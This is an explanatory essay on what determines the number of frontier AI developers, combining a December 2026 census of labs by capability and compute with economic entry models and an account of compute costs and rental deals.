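# What determines how many organisations develop frontier AI, and what that means for strategy

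## Who develops frontier AI and how to count them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build these systems, nearly all in the United States or China. It is an open question whether people choose that number or whether costs and competition determine it.

The number of frontier AI developers matters to anyone with a plan for making AI go well. Some plans rely on one careful developer being far enough ahead to slow down at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. Others rely on several developers of similar strength, who check one another or make agreements. If governments and companies can set the number, a strategist can argue for the one the plan needs. But the strategist has to predict the number and plan for it if it depends on the price of chips and how quickly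 developers can imitate one another. A plan can also fail because it is based on the wrong count, such as two developers when nine mattered.

### How developers make and sell a model

A frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well what comes next. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model works on hard problems in virtual environments where software can check the answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct ones. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes this as learning by doing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. Denain and Wu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that before the final training run, developers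 also use computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

All of this is fixed cost, which the developer pays before the first sale and which does not grow with use. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, mostly the computing power needed to run the model again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes back. Such prices have to cover the marginal cost and contribute to the fixed cost. Both costs are substantial. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for research and training and the other half for serving users.

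### Three yardsticks

A frontier developer is defined here as an organisation whose best model matches the most capable model in existence or trails it by no more than a stated number of months. The count depends heavily on the number of months chosen, as the figures below show. Other definitions are also used and give different counts.

One way to count frontier developers is by computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimates how much the leading developers use, in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Its estimates so far cover five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was Elon Musk's xAI before it became part of SpaceX. At the end of 2025, each used between about 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch would in principle include the leading Chinese developers, which compete with fewer resources, but it has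 not yet estimated their computing power. The count of five therefore partly reflects which developers Epoch estimated first.

Epoch counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. A count by owner would include cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent chips to the developers. The difference is large. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), frontier developers used less than half of them.

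Computing power is an input, though, and developers differ in how much capability they get from it. Capability is closer to what most strategists care about, and the most convenient measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method infers which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models tested on more than one. Models that do well on the harder benchmarks then get higher scores.

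Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets an arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model that scores 160 is not "7% more capable" than GPT-5 in any useful sense, and the spacing between scores depends on modelling choices. Turning scores into dates is safer. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

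Revenue is the remaining measure, and it makes the field look most concentrated. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Revenue is a poor measure for Google and Meta, because much of the value of their models comes through other products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), for instance, credits Meta's AI work with improving its ad targeting, a gain that isn't recorded as model sales.

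### The census for December 2026

The table compares the main developers. For each developer's best model, the ECI column gives the time between its release and the first release, by any developer, of a model that scored at least as high. It uses Epoch's scores for models released up to mid-August 2026. The last column gives October and November scores on a different index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A dash means that the company's published summaries included no score.

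| Developer | In Epoch's compute data | Months behind on the ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | yes | 0 | 65 |
| OpenAI (US) | yes | 0 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | yes | 5 | 60 |
| Meta (US) | yes | 6 | 50 |
| SpaceXAI (US) | yes | 6 | – |
| Moonshot (China) | no | 4 | 46 |
| Alibaba (China) | no | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | no | 6 | 32 |
| Z.ai (China) | no | 7 | 32 |
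| Mistral (France) | no | 16 | – |
| Amazon (US) | no | no score since 2024 | – |

With a cut-off of three months, the ECI gives two frontier developers. At six months there are six, with Meta exactly at the cut-off, and at seven months there are nine. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, which most writers never state.

The order in the middle of the column means little. Epoch's 90% intervals extend roughly two and a half points either side of each score, which is about two months of progress, and every developer from Moonshot down to Meta is within about two points of the others. The lags for Meta and DeepSeek are also sensitive to small changes in score. Scoring about a tenth of a point lower would have raised either developer's lag to nearly eight months. Mistral's figure is based on a model from April 2026. Amazon's only scored model dates from December 2024, so the index doesn't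 show where Amazon stands now.

The top of the rankings changed during the autumn. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version of the index from Artificial Analysis (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it by one point. By mid-November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google third. Anthropic and OpenAI also held the top two places on the ECI that month, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

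Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up the leading group as of December 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI have comparable computing power but weaker models. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports scores of 69% for Google, 67% for Anthropic, 63% for OpenAI, 58% for Meta and 55% for SpaceXAI on a test that weights finance, coding, legal and tax tasks by their share of the US economy.

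The Chinese developers are harder to place, because their measured distance from the leader depends heavily on the tests. On the ECI in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of its benchmarks and moved 60% of its index to private questions or answers, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released. The gap may have grown because followers tune their models to public tests, or because the new tests lean towards science and obscure knowledge, where Artificial Analysis found the gap widest. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on one of the nine component tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Epoch AI's estimates of the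 lag also vary by subject, from four months for open-weight models in general (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) to six or seven months in cybersecurity.

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, but developers also hold models back. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already has a newer internal model than the one it sells, though the two are reasonably close in capability. If the leaders start keeping much stronger models to themselves, a count of public models will overstate how many developers are near the frontier.

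### Why observers disagree

Published counts run from two to five, and most of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. In May 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts accepted that five companies had been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, but it counted only the two it judged to be setting the pace, OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its evidence was an informal survey of coding tools in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini. A count of pace-setters can go out of date within two or three releases. Second Thoughts itself said it would be unwise to dismiss Google, and about five months later Google briefly held first place.

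Goldstein and Salib count "three, maybe three and a half" developers at the leading edge, with no lag allowed. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the half is xAI. Counting xAI as a half looks generous now, given SpaceXAI's scores. The count of three looks solid, since every model to take the top ECI score between GPT-4 in March 2023 and August 2026 came from one of those three companies. But Goldstein and Salib also describe many developers whose models would have led the field six months earlier, and they count these as real competitors. They disagree with people who see a dangerously concentrated industry largely over whether a product six months old belongs in the same market.

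In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* (early 2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked the same five American developers that Epoch tracks. Anthropic came first for model quality, talent and automation of its own research, but last for data and computing power. Google came first for data and computing power and had the best average. Ranking developers by computing power is therefore not the same as ranking them by capability.

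### Entries and exits since 2020

From 2023, when Epoch's scores begin, the table dates a developer's entry by its first scored model. If the developer has since dropped out of the data, the table dates its exit by its last scored model.

| Year | Entries | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI (GPT-3, 2020), Anthropic (founded 2021) | |
| 2023 | Meta (February), Stability AI and Technology Innovation Institute (April), Google and MosaicML (May), Baichuan and Z.ai (June), Alibaba and Mistral (September), 01.AI and DeepSeek (November) | MosaicML (June), Stability AI (July), Baichuan (September) |
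| 2024 | Amazon and xAI (December) | 01.AI (March), Technology Innovation Institute (May) |
| 2025 | Moonshot (July) | |
| 2026 | MiniMax (February), Thinking Machines (July) | xAI as a separate company (by May) |

These dates are rough, because a company may exist for years before Epoch scores one of its models and may carry on after its last score. Still, none of the five developers that dropped out had been near the front. The best model among them, 01.AI's Yi-34B, scored about nine points below GPT-4, which was then eight months old. No developer that has held the top score has dropped out. Moonshot, meanwhile, took a year to go from its first scored model to about four months behind the leader.

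### Companies, countries and decision-makers

Whether a strategist should count companies or countries depends on the problem. Of the nine developers within seven months of the leader, five are in the United States and four are in China. Someone designing a treaty may need to count only those two governments, but someone worried that a single reckless developer could cause a disaster needs to count all nine, and probably some further behind. The number of countries also depends on how much lag is allowed. In the August data, a three-month cut-off includes only American developers, while a five-month cut-off also includes China.

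The companies are also not wholly independent of one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic rents part of its capacity from Google, a direct rival. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A company that rents capacity to a competitor could, in principle, decline to renew the contract. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI instead depend on their parent companies to allocate chips to them.

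Governments also tie the companies together. In autumn 2026, all five American developers and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to stronger internal controls and monitoring, and Google put Gemini 4 Argon through the US government's process for access before release. Both arrangements are voluntary, so for now each developer still decides separately what to train. A binding version of either could reduce the number of independent decision-makers even if all five companies stayed in the market.

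## How fixed costs and market size limit the number of firms

The December 2026 census put three developers in the leading group and six more within seven months of the leader. Economists explain numbers like these by comparing the cost of entering a market with what customers spend in it. A market can support only as many firms as can earn back their fixed costs, so the number of developers should fall as training gets more expensive and rise as the market grows. But developers choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more when more revenue is available.

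### What makes a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Economists express this by saying that the cost function is subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting Q into Q1 and Q2. Suppose that training a model costs F and serving each request costs c. One developer can then serve Q requests for F + cQ. Two developers who share the same requests spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train a model. One developer is always cheaper, by exactly F.

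By this test, any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost is a natural monopoly. That includes video games, which many companies make, so high fixed costs and low marginal costs can't be enough to leave a market with one firm.

Goldstein and Salib use a ping-pong ball factory to explain why an industry that looks like a natural monopoly may not be one. Once the factory is at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could, and the first firm then loses the advantage of being the only producer. They add that airlines and power plants also look like natural monopolies but aren't. I think the example applies less well to AI.

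A developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, but it can run another copy of the model on them without training it again.

A stronger reason is that subadditivity concerns the industry's total costs, which firms don't consider when deciding whether to enter. A second developer enters if its own revenue will cover its own costs. Society then pays for training twice, but both developers can make money if the market is big enough. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, treats a market as a natural monopoly when a second entrant would make a loss. This condition is much harder to meet than subadditivity, and it is the relevant one for predicting the number of developers.

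### Entry when the fixed cost is given

In the standard entry model, many identical firms first decide whether to pay the fixed cost F, and those that pay it then compete for customers. Firms keep entering until one more would push each firm's earnings below F.

Calculating the number of firms requires an assumption about how they compete. Suppose customers spend a total of S whatever the price, and firms engage in Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses a quantity and the price adjusts until customers buy everything. In AI, this could mean that developers reserve chips to serve users and prices settle at the level that keeps the chips busy.

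If total output is Q, the price is S/Q. A firm that produces one more unit earns that price but also lowers the price of everything else it sells. With n identical firms, each stops expanding when

(S/Q) × (1 − 1/n) = c.

The left side is the extra revenue from one more unit, and the right side is its cost. It follows that each firm keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after paying its marginal costs. Its revenue is S/n, so before fixed costs it earns

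(S/n) × (1/n) = S/n².

Entry stops when S/n² = F, which gives

n = √(S/F).

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year and each developer has a fixed cost of $4 billion a year to stay in the market. The market has room for five developers, each of which has revenue of $20 billion, pays $16 billion to serve its customers and has $4 billion left to cover its fixed cost. A sixth developer would cut the amount each has left to about $2.8 billion, which is less than the fixed cost, so all six would lose money.

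If the market grows to $400 billion, there is room for 10 developers. The number only doubles, because competition among more firms cuts the margin over marginal cost from 20% to 10%. Polo uses a different demand curve and gets a slightly different formula, but the number still rises with S and falls with F. When marginal costs are constant, the number depends only on the ratio of S to F.

The formula also implies that n equals a typical firm's revenue divided by its fixed cost (20/4 = 5 in the example). This is a convenient way to test claims about real developers.

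### Harsher price competition leaves room for fewer firms

Cournot competition is fairly mild. If two firms instead sell identical products and post prices, every customer goes to the cheaper one. Each firm then undercuts the other until the price equals the marginal cost, and neither can cover the fixed cost F. A second firm that foresees this won't enter, so the market has one firm however large it is. A cartel has the opposite effect because its high prices leave room for more firms.

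Most markets are somewhere in between. Polo gives a profit formula for firms that compete on price with similar products, with similarity measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the entry cost is 4% of what a monopolist would earn, the market has room for 12 firms at a similarity of 0.5, three at 0.9 and only one at 0.99.

To assess how similar AI models are, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked at a leaderboard on which people judge which of two models' answers is better. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model had about a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's. They concluded that the models were close substitutes and that competition was close to the kind in which firms undercut each other's prices. Many observers said that prices barely covered the cost of serving users.

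Goldstein and Salib think that the products differ more than this suggests. Some users prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one model for mathematics and another for code, and may pay for both. Two years after Korinek and Vipra's snapshot, three companies still share the lead. Either the products differ more than the votes suggested, or investors have been covering fixed costs that prices are too low to cover.

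Goldstein and Salib cite fierce competition and falling prices as signs that AI isn't heading for monopoly. These are good signs that no firm has monopoly power now, but in entry models, fiercer competition means fewer firms can survive.

### When developers choose the fixed cost

In the model above, technology determines the fixed cost F, as when a factory has to be a certain size to work at all. But an AI developer chooses its training budget, and can spend more to get a better AI model and take customers from its rivals. Those rivals can then spend more too.

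Economists call costs of this type endogenous sunk costs. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) analysed them and tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Firms in these markets compete through advertising, but the same logic applies to research that improves a product.

Let u be the quality of a firm's product, measured by what customers will pay for it. Reaching quality u costs

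F = k·u^β,

where k is a constant and β determines how steeply the cost climbs. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose their quality, then compete in quantities as before. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar.

**Earnings.** A firm with a better product can charge proportionally more for it. Solving the quantity stage shows that a firm with a share s of customer spending earns S·s² before fixed costs. With equal shares, this is S/n² again. If the firm has quality u and its n − 1 rivals have quality v, its share is

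s = 1 − (n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)u/v).

**The gain from better quality.** Start with all firms at the same quality and let one raise its quality by a small proportion g (0.01 for 1%). Its share rises by g(n − 1)²/n², and its earnings rise by

g × 2S(n − 1)²/n³.

**The cost of better quality.** The same improvement raises the fixed cost by g × βF. The firm stops improving its product when the gain equals the cost:

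βF = 2S(n − 1)²/n³.

**Free entry.** Firms enter until F = S/n². Substituting this for F makes S cancel from both sides, which leaves (n − 1)²/n = β/2, or

n + 1/n − 2 = β/2.

In this model, the number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. A larger market increases the return on a better product, so every firm raises its fixed cost in proportion to the market, and no more firms can enter profitably. With β = 8/3, for example, there are three firms whether the market is worth $100 billion or $400 billion, but each spends about $11 billion on quality in the smaller market and about $44 billion in the larger one.

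### What scaling laws imply for the number

Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's performance and its training compute. If customers' willingness to pay rises as compute to the power α, and a developer pays the same price per unit of compute however much it buys, then the cost of reaching quality u rises as u to the power 1/α. In this case, β = 1/α.

| β | α | Rise in willingness to pay when compute doubles | Number of firms |
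|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% | about 2.6 |
| 8/3 | 0.375 | 30% | 3 |
| 6.4 | 0.16 | 11% | 5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4% | about 12 |

The formula can give a fraction because it treats n as continuous. In practice, a result of 2.6 means the market supports two profitable firms, because all three would lose money if a third entered.

The market can support more firms when returns to compute diminish steeply. If doubling the training budget makes a model only 4% more valuable, no firm can drive out rivals by outspending them. If it makes the model 41% more valuable, firms keep raising their spending until only two can afford to continue. The number would fall to one only if doubling compute more than doubled what customers would pay.

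Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If willingness to pay were proportional to performance, a hundredfold increase in compute per doubling would imply about five firms, and a thousandfold increase about seven. But there is no strong reason to expect it to be proportional, because a model that is slightly better on a test may be able to finish a job that its rivals can't, and a customer might pay several times as much for that. Scaling laws for test performance therefore don't give us the α in this formula.

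The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes identical firms that choose their spending simultaneously, pay the same price for chips and have to cover their costs without help from investors. It also assumes quality comes only from a firm's own fixed spending. If followers can copy the leader cheaply, there is room for more firms than the table shows. The same is probably true if developers improve answers by letting the model compute for longer on each request, since that raises the marginal cost instead of the fixed cost. Unequal access to chips would tend to reduce the number of firms.

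The exact cancellation of S is also specific to this version of the model. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) uses Sutton's fuller model, in which every firm also pays a minimum cost to enter. While the market is small, firms pay only this minimum, and the number of firms grows as √(S/F). Beyond a critical market size, they start to compete on quality. With the paper's example values, the number of firms rises to just over three, then gradually falls towards 2.6 as the market keeps growing. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

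There isn't always a limit on the number of firms either, because large markets stay concentrated only if customers respond strongly enough to what firms spend. Polo describes a simpler model, by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and firms compete only through advertising. Each firm's market share is proportional to its advertising spending raised to a power. If the power is 1.5, the number of firms approaches three in a very large market, and if it is 2, the number approaches two. But if the power is 1 or less, the number grows without limit as the market grows.

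### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the case early, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). According to Goldstein and Salib, the argument is that because training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, the average cost per query keeps falling as use grows. Narechania called such applications "computationally subadditive", but conceded that software's fixed costs are modest compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid.

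In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a similar conclusion. They expected the market for the most capable general-purpose models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition behind the frontier. The distinction has held up well, as the census shows.

Their 2024 paper divides the costs into three parts: a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low variable cost for running it. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. OpenAI was then charging $1 per 100,000 tokens for GPT-4o, which was probably close to what it cost to serve them. At that rate, the training run cost as much as serving 13 trillion tokens.

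Those figures also show that economies of scale weaken as a developer grows. A developer that serves 130 trillion tokens adds 10% to its cost per token to pay for such a training run, and a developer that serves twice as many adds 5%. The larger developer always has a lower cost per token, but a small difference in quality or taste could easily outweigh that advantage.

Korinek and Vipra's stronger argument is that the fixed cost keeps rising. As the investment needed for a leading model grows, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. They think this helps explain why Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai gave up their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for instance, hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether it will grow faster than the fixed cost.

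The number of firms, n = √(S/F), rises with customer spending (S) and falls with fixed costs (F). By one estimate, spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. If fixed costs triple annually while customer spending only doubles, the number of firms falls by about 18% a year and nearly halves in three years. If customer spending also triples, the number stays the same.

Goldstein and Salib group these works with a study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), and object that they all predate both the shift to reinforcement learning and DeepSeek's cheap near-frontier model. The objection applies more strongly to followers than to leaders, because DeepSeek showed that a model slightly behind the best could be cheap to train, which is little evidence of what it costs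 to stay in front.

If newcomers could enter easily, having few firms might do less harm. Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. In the strict theory of contestable markets, though, the threat of entry keeps prices down only if an entrant can recover its investment when it leaves. A developer can resell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent training a model that rivals have overtaken.

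Polo's example is the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s. Aircraft could move easily between routes, but the established airlines kept the most profitable airport slots and continued to dominate their main hubs.

### Comparing the fixed cost with the market

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs look large in isolation but not when compared with potential demand. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. By comparison, they put OpenAI's cost of serving users at perhaps $5 billion and its 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. They argue that fixed training costs of this size don't exclude competitors.

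The model with a given fixed cost supports the principle. Dividing revenue of $13 billion by a fixed cost of $1 billion gives room for 13 developers of OpenAI's size. The $1 billion is doubtful, however, because on these figures OpenAI should have made a profit of about $7 billion. Goldstein and Salib themselves note that frontier developers run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to research, development and growth.

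Much of that spending is also a fixed cost, because a developer that stops doing research soon falls behind. If every cost except serving users counts as fixed, OpenAI's fixed costs were above $8 billion, and the same division gives fewer than two developers. That estimate is probably too low, since developers spend now to earn revenue later. If developers expect their revenue to double, the estimate rises back to about three. But because the estimate ranges from 13 to below two depending on which costs count as fixed, the price of the final training run is a poor guide to how many developers the market can support.

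Sutton's model raises a deeper problem for the reply. If developers choose their fixed costs, a low ratio of training cost to revenue may only mean that they are still increasing their spending. Market growth then leads to bigger training budgets rather than more developers. The model also weakens Korinek and Vipra's worry that investment could outrun the market indefinitely, because firms set their investment according to the revenue they expect. In this model, fixed costs and revenue eventually grow together, and the number of developers settles at the level β implies.

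Goldstein and Salib's argument about diminishing returns is therefore their better one. They use it mainly to explain why followers can catch up cheaply, but in Sutton's model diminishing returns also raise the number of developers that can afford to compete at the frontier.

They imagine a competitive future in which four AI companies in 2045 each have annual revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of about 1%, because they charge little more than the marginal cost of running their models. If training has to come out of that 1%, each company can spend at most $100 billion a year on it. In Sutton's model, each of four firms in a $40 trillion market would spend $2.5 trillion. The four companies could keep to the smaller budget only if spending more would win them very few customers.

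The industry's short history fits the idea that firms choose their fixed costs better than the idea that those costs are given, at least among the leading developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and by 2025 OpenAI alone was earning more than four times that. If fixed costs had stayed constant, this growth should have more than doubled the number of leading developers. Instead, training budgets rose and the same three companies stayed in the lead. Three years of one industry is limited evidence, and a shortage of chips or researchers could also have kept newcomers out.

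## The cost and supply of computing power

A shortage of chips could keep newcomers out even if the market had room for them. A developer needs both money for computing power and a supplier willing to sell or rent it the chips. The cost has risen for a decade, and in 2026 even Anthropic, which had plenty of money, couldn't get all the chips it wanted.

### How the bill grew

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looked at 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. It calculated the cost of each final training run as the electricity used plus the value the chips lost during the run. Chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of their purchase price. By this measure, the cost of a leading training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year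 from 2016, and GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million.

The previous section's estimate of $100 million for GPT-4 is compatible with this, because estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and experiments and staff cost extra. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million.

However, the chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million. A company that had to buy its own chips would have needed the $800 million before it could start, while one that could rent them for a few months would have needed much closer to $40 million.

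Cottier and colleagues expected rising costs to produce a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Developers' total spending on computing power is already far above that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but OpenAI started from a higher level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

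Some of the recent growth reflects higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand for Claude exceeded what it had booked. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to fill the gap, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts.

### Training, experiments and serving users

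These totals cover much more than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, about 10% of it on final runs. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that each spent less than $220 million over a year.

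A follower that already knows which ideas work might skip some of the experiments that make up much of the rest, which would explain MiniMax's higher share. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and estimates for only three companies, with wide error margins, are too little evidence to tell whether this explanation is right.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least $5.9 billion, about two thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. OpenAI's even split between research and serving in 2025 is therefore not a general rule.

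Most of Anthropic's compute bill is therefore a fixed cost. Its revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, so by the previous section's test (revenue divided by fixed cost), there is room for fewer than three developers of its size, even before counting salaries. As with OpenAI's figures, this estimate is probably somewhat too low.

Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool, so it can move capacity from serving customers to research when it wants to train a larger model. Its total capacity is therefore a better guide to what it could train than the cost of its last training run.

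### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Of the five, only Google and Meta are also among the developers with the most computing power available. The table gives how much developers used, in millions of H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's data on chip users.

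| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

These figures refine Epoch AI's rougher estimates from May 2026, which were that Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents and that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the five developers used about four times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, while the world's total roughly tripled.

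Very few of these figures come from published chip counts. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimates that this much power could run 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices, adjusts for growth during the year, and gets a similar figure of 1.64 million.

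The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because its power capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI multiplies this capacity by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt to get 1.19 million. It uses a lower rate than it does for OpenAI because roughly half of Anthropic's capacity consists of Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure, but Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. One Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, accounts for about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

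Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the use of 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Google owned 5 million, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them were running and that Google DeepMind could use 46% of those. The 46% is partly guesswork, since Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for search and advertising. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power at the end of 2025.

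### What renting makes possible

Renting computing power let OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier without building data centres, but it left them dependent on a handful of suppliers. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic warned investors about its reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing models and have other ties to Anthropic, including as investors.

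Long contracts reduce the risk of losing capacity or paying more for it, but they make renting much more like owning, because the customer has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon minimum payments of more than $110 billion each, running to 2033 and 2036, whether or not it uses the chips. In September, such commitments made up about 80% of its planned infrastructure spending. By November, its total commitments had reached about $895 billion. Anthropic has also started leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it, which makes it less dependent on its rivals' clouds.

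In May 2026 Anthropic also began renting computing power from a direct competitor, xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. xAI had built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, installing the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in about 122 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). By May the site had more than 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic rented the whole site and part of the newer Colossus 2.

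Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Eight days after the filing that disclosed these terms, Elon Musk said SpaceX had committed to only 180 days and had itself asked for the short term. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes him as saying that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point".

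Both sides had good reasons for the deal. Anthropic needed computing power faster than its other suppliers could deliver it, and it raised usage limits for its coding customers as soon as it had the new capacity. SpaceX's AI division had lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $0.8 billion, and it was moving its own training to Colossus 2.

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that further agreements raised the arrangement's ceiling to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice starting in early 2027. The title refers to Musk's description of Anthropic's AI in February, three months before the lease became public.

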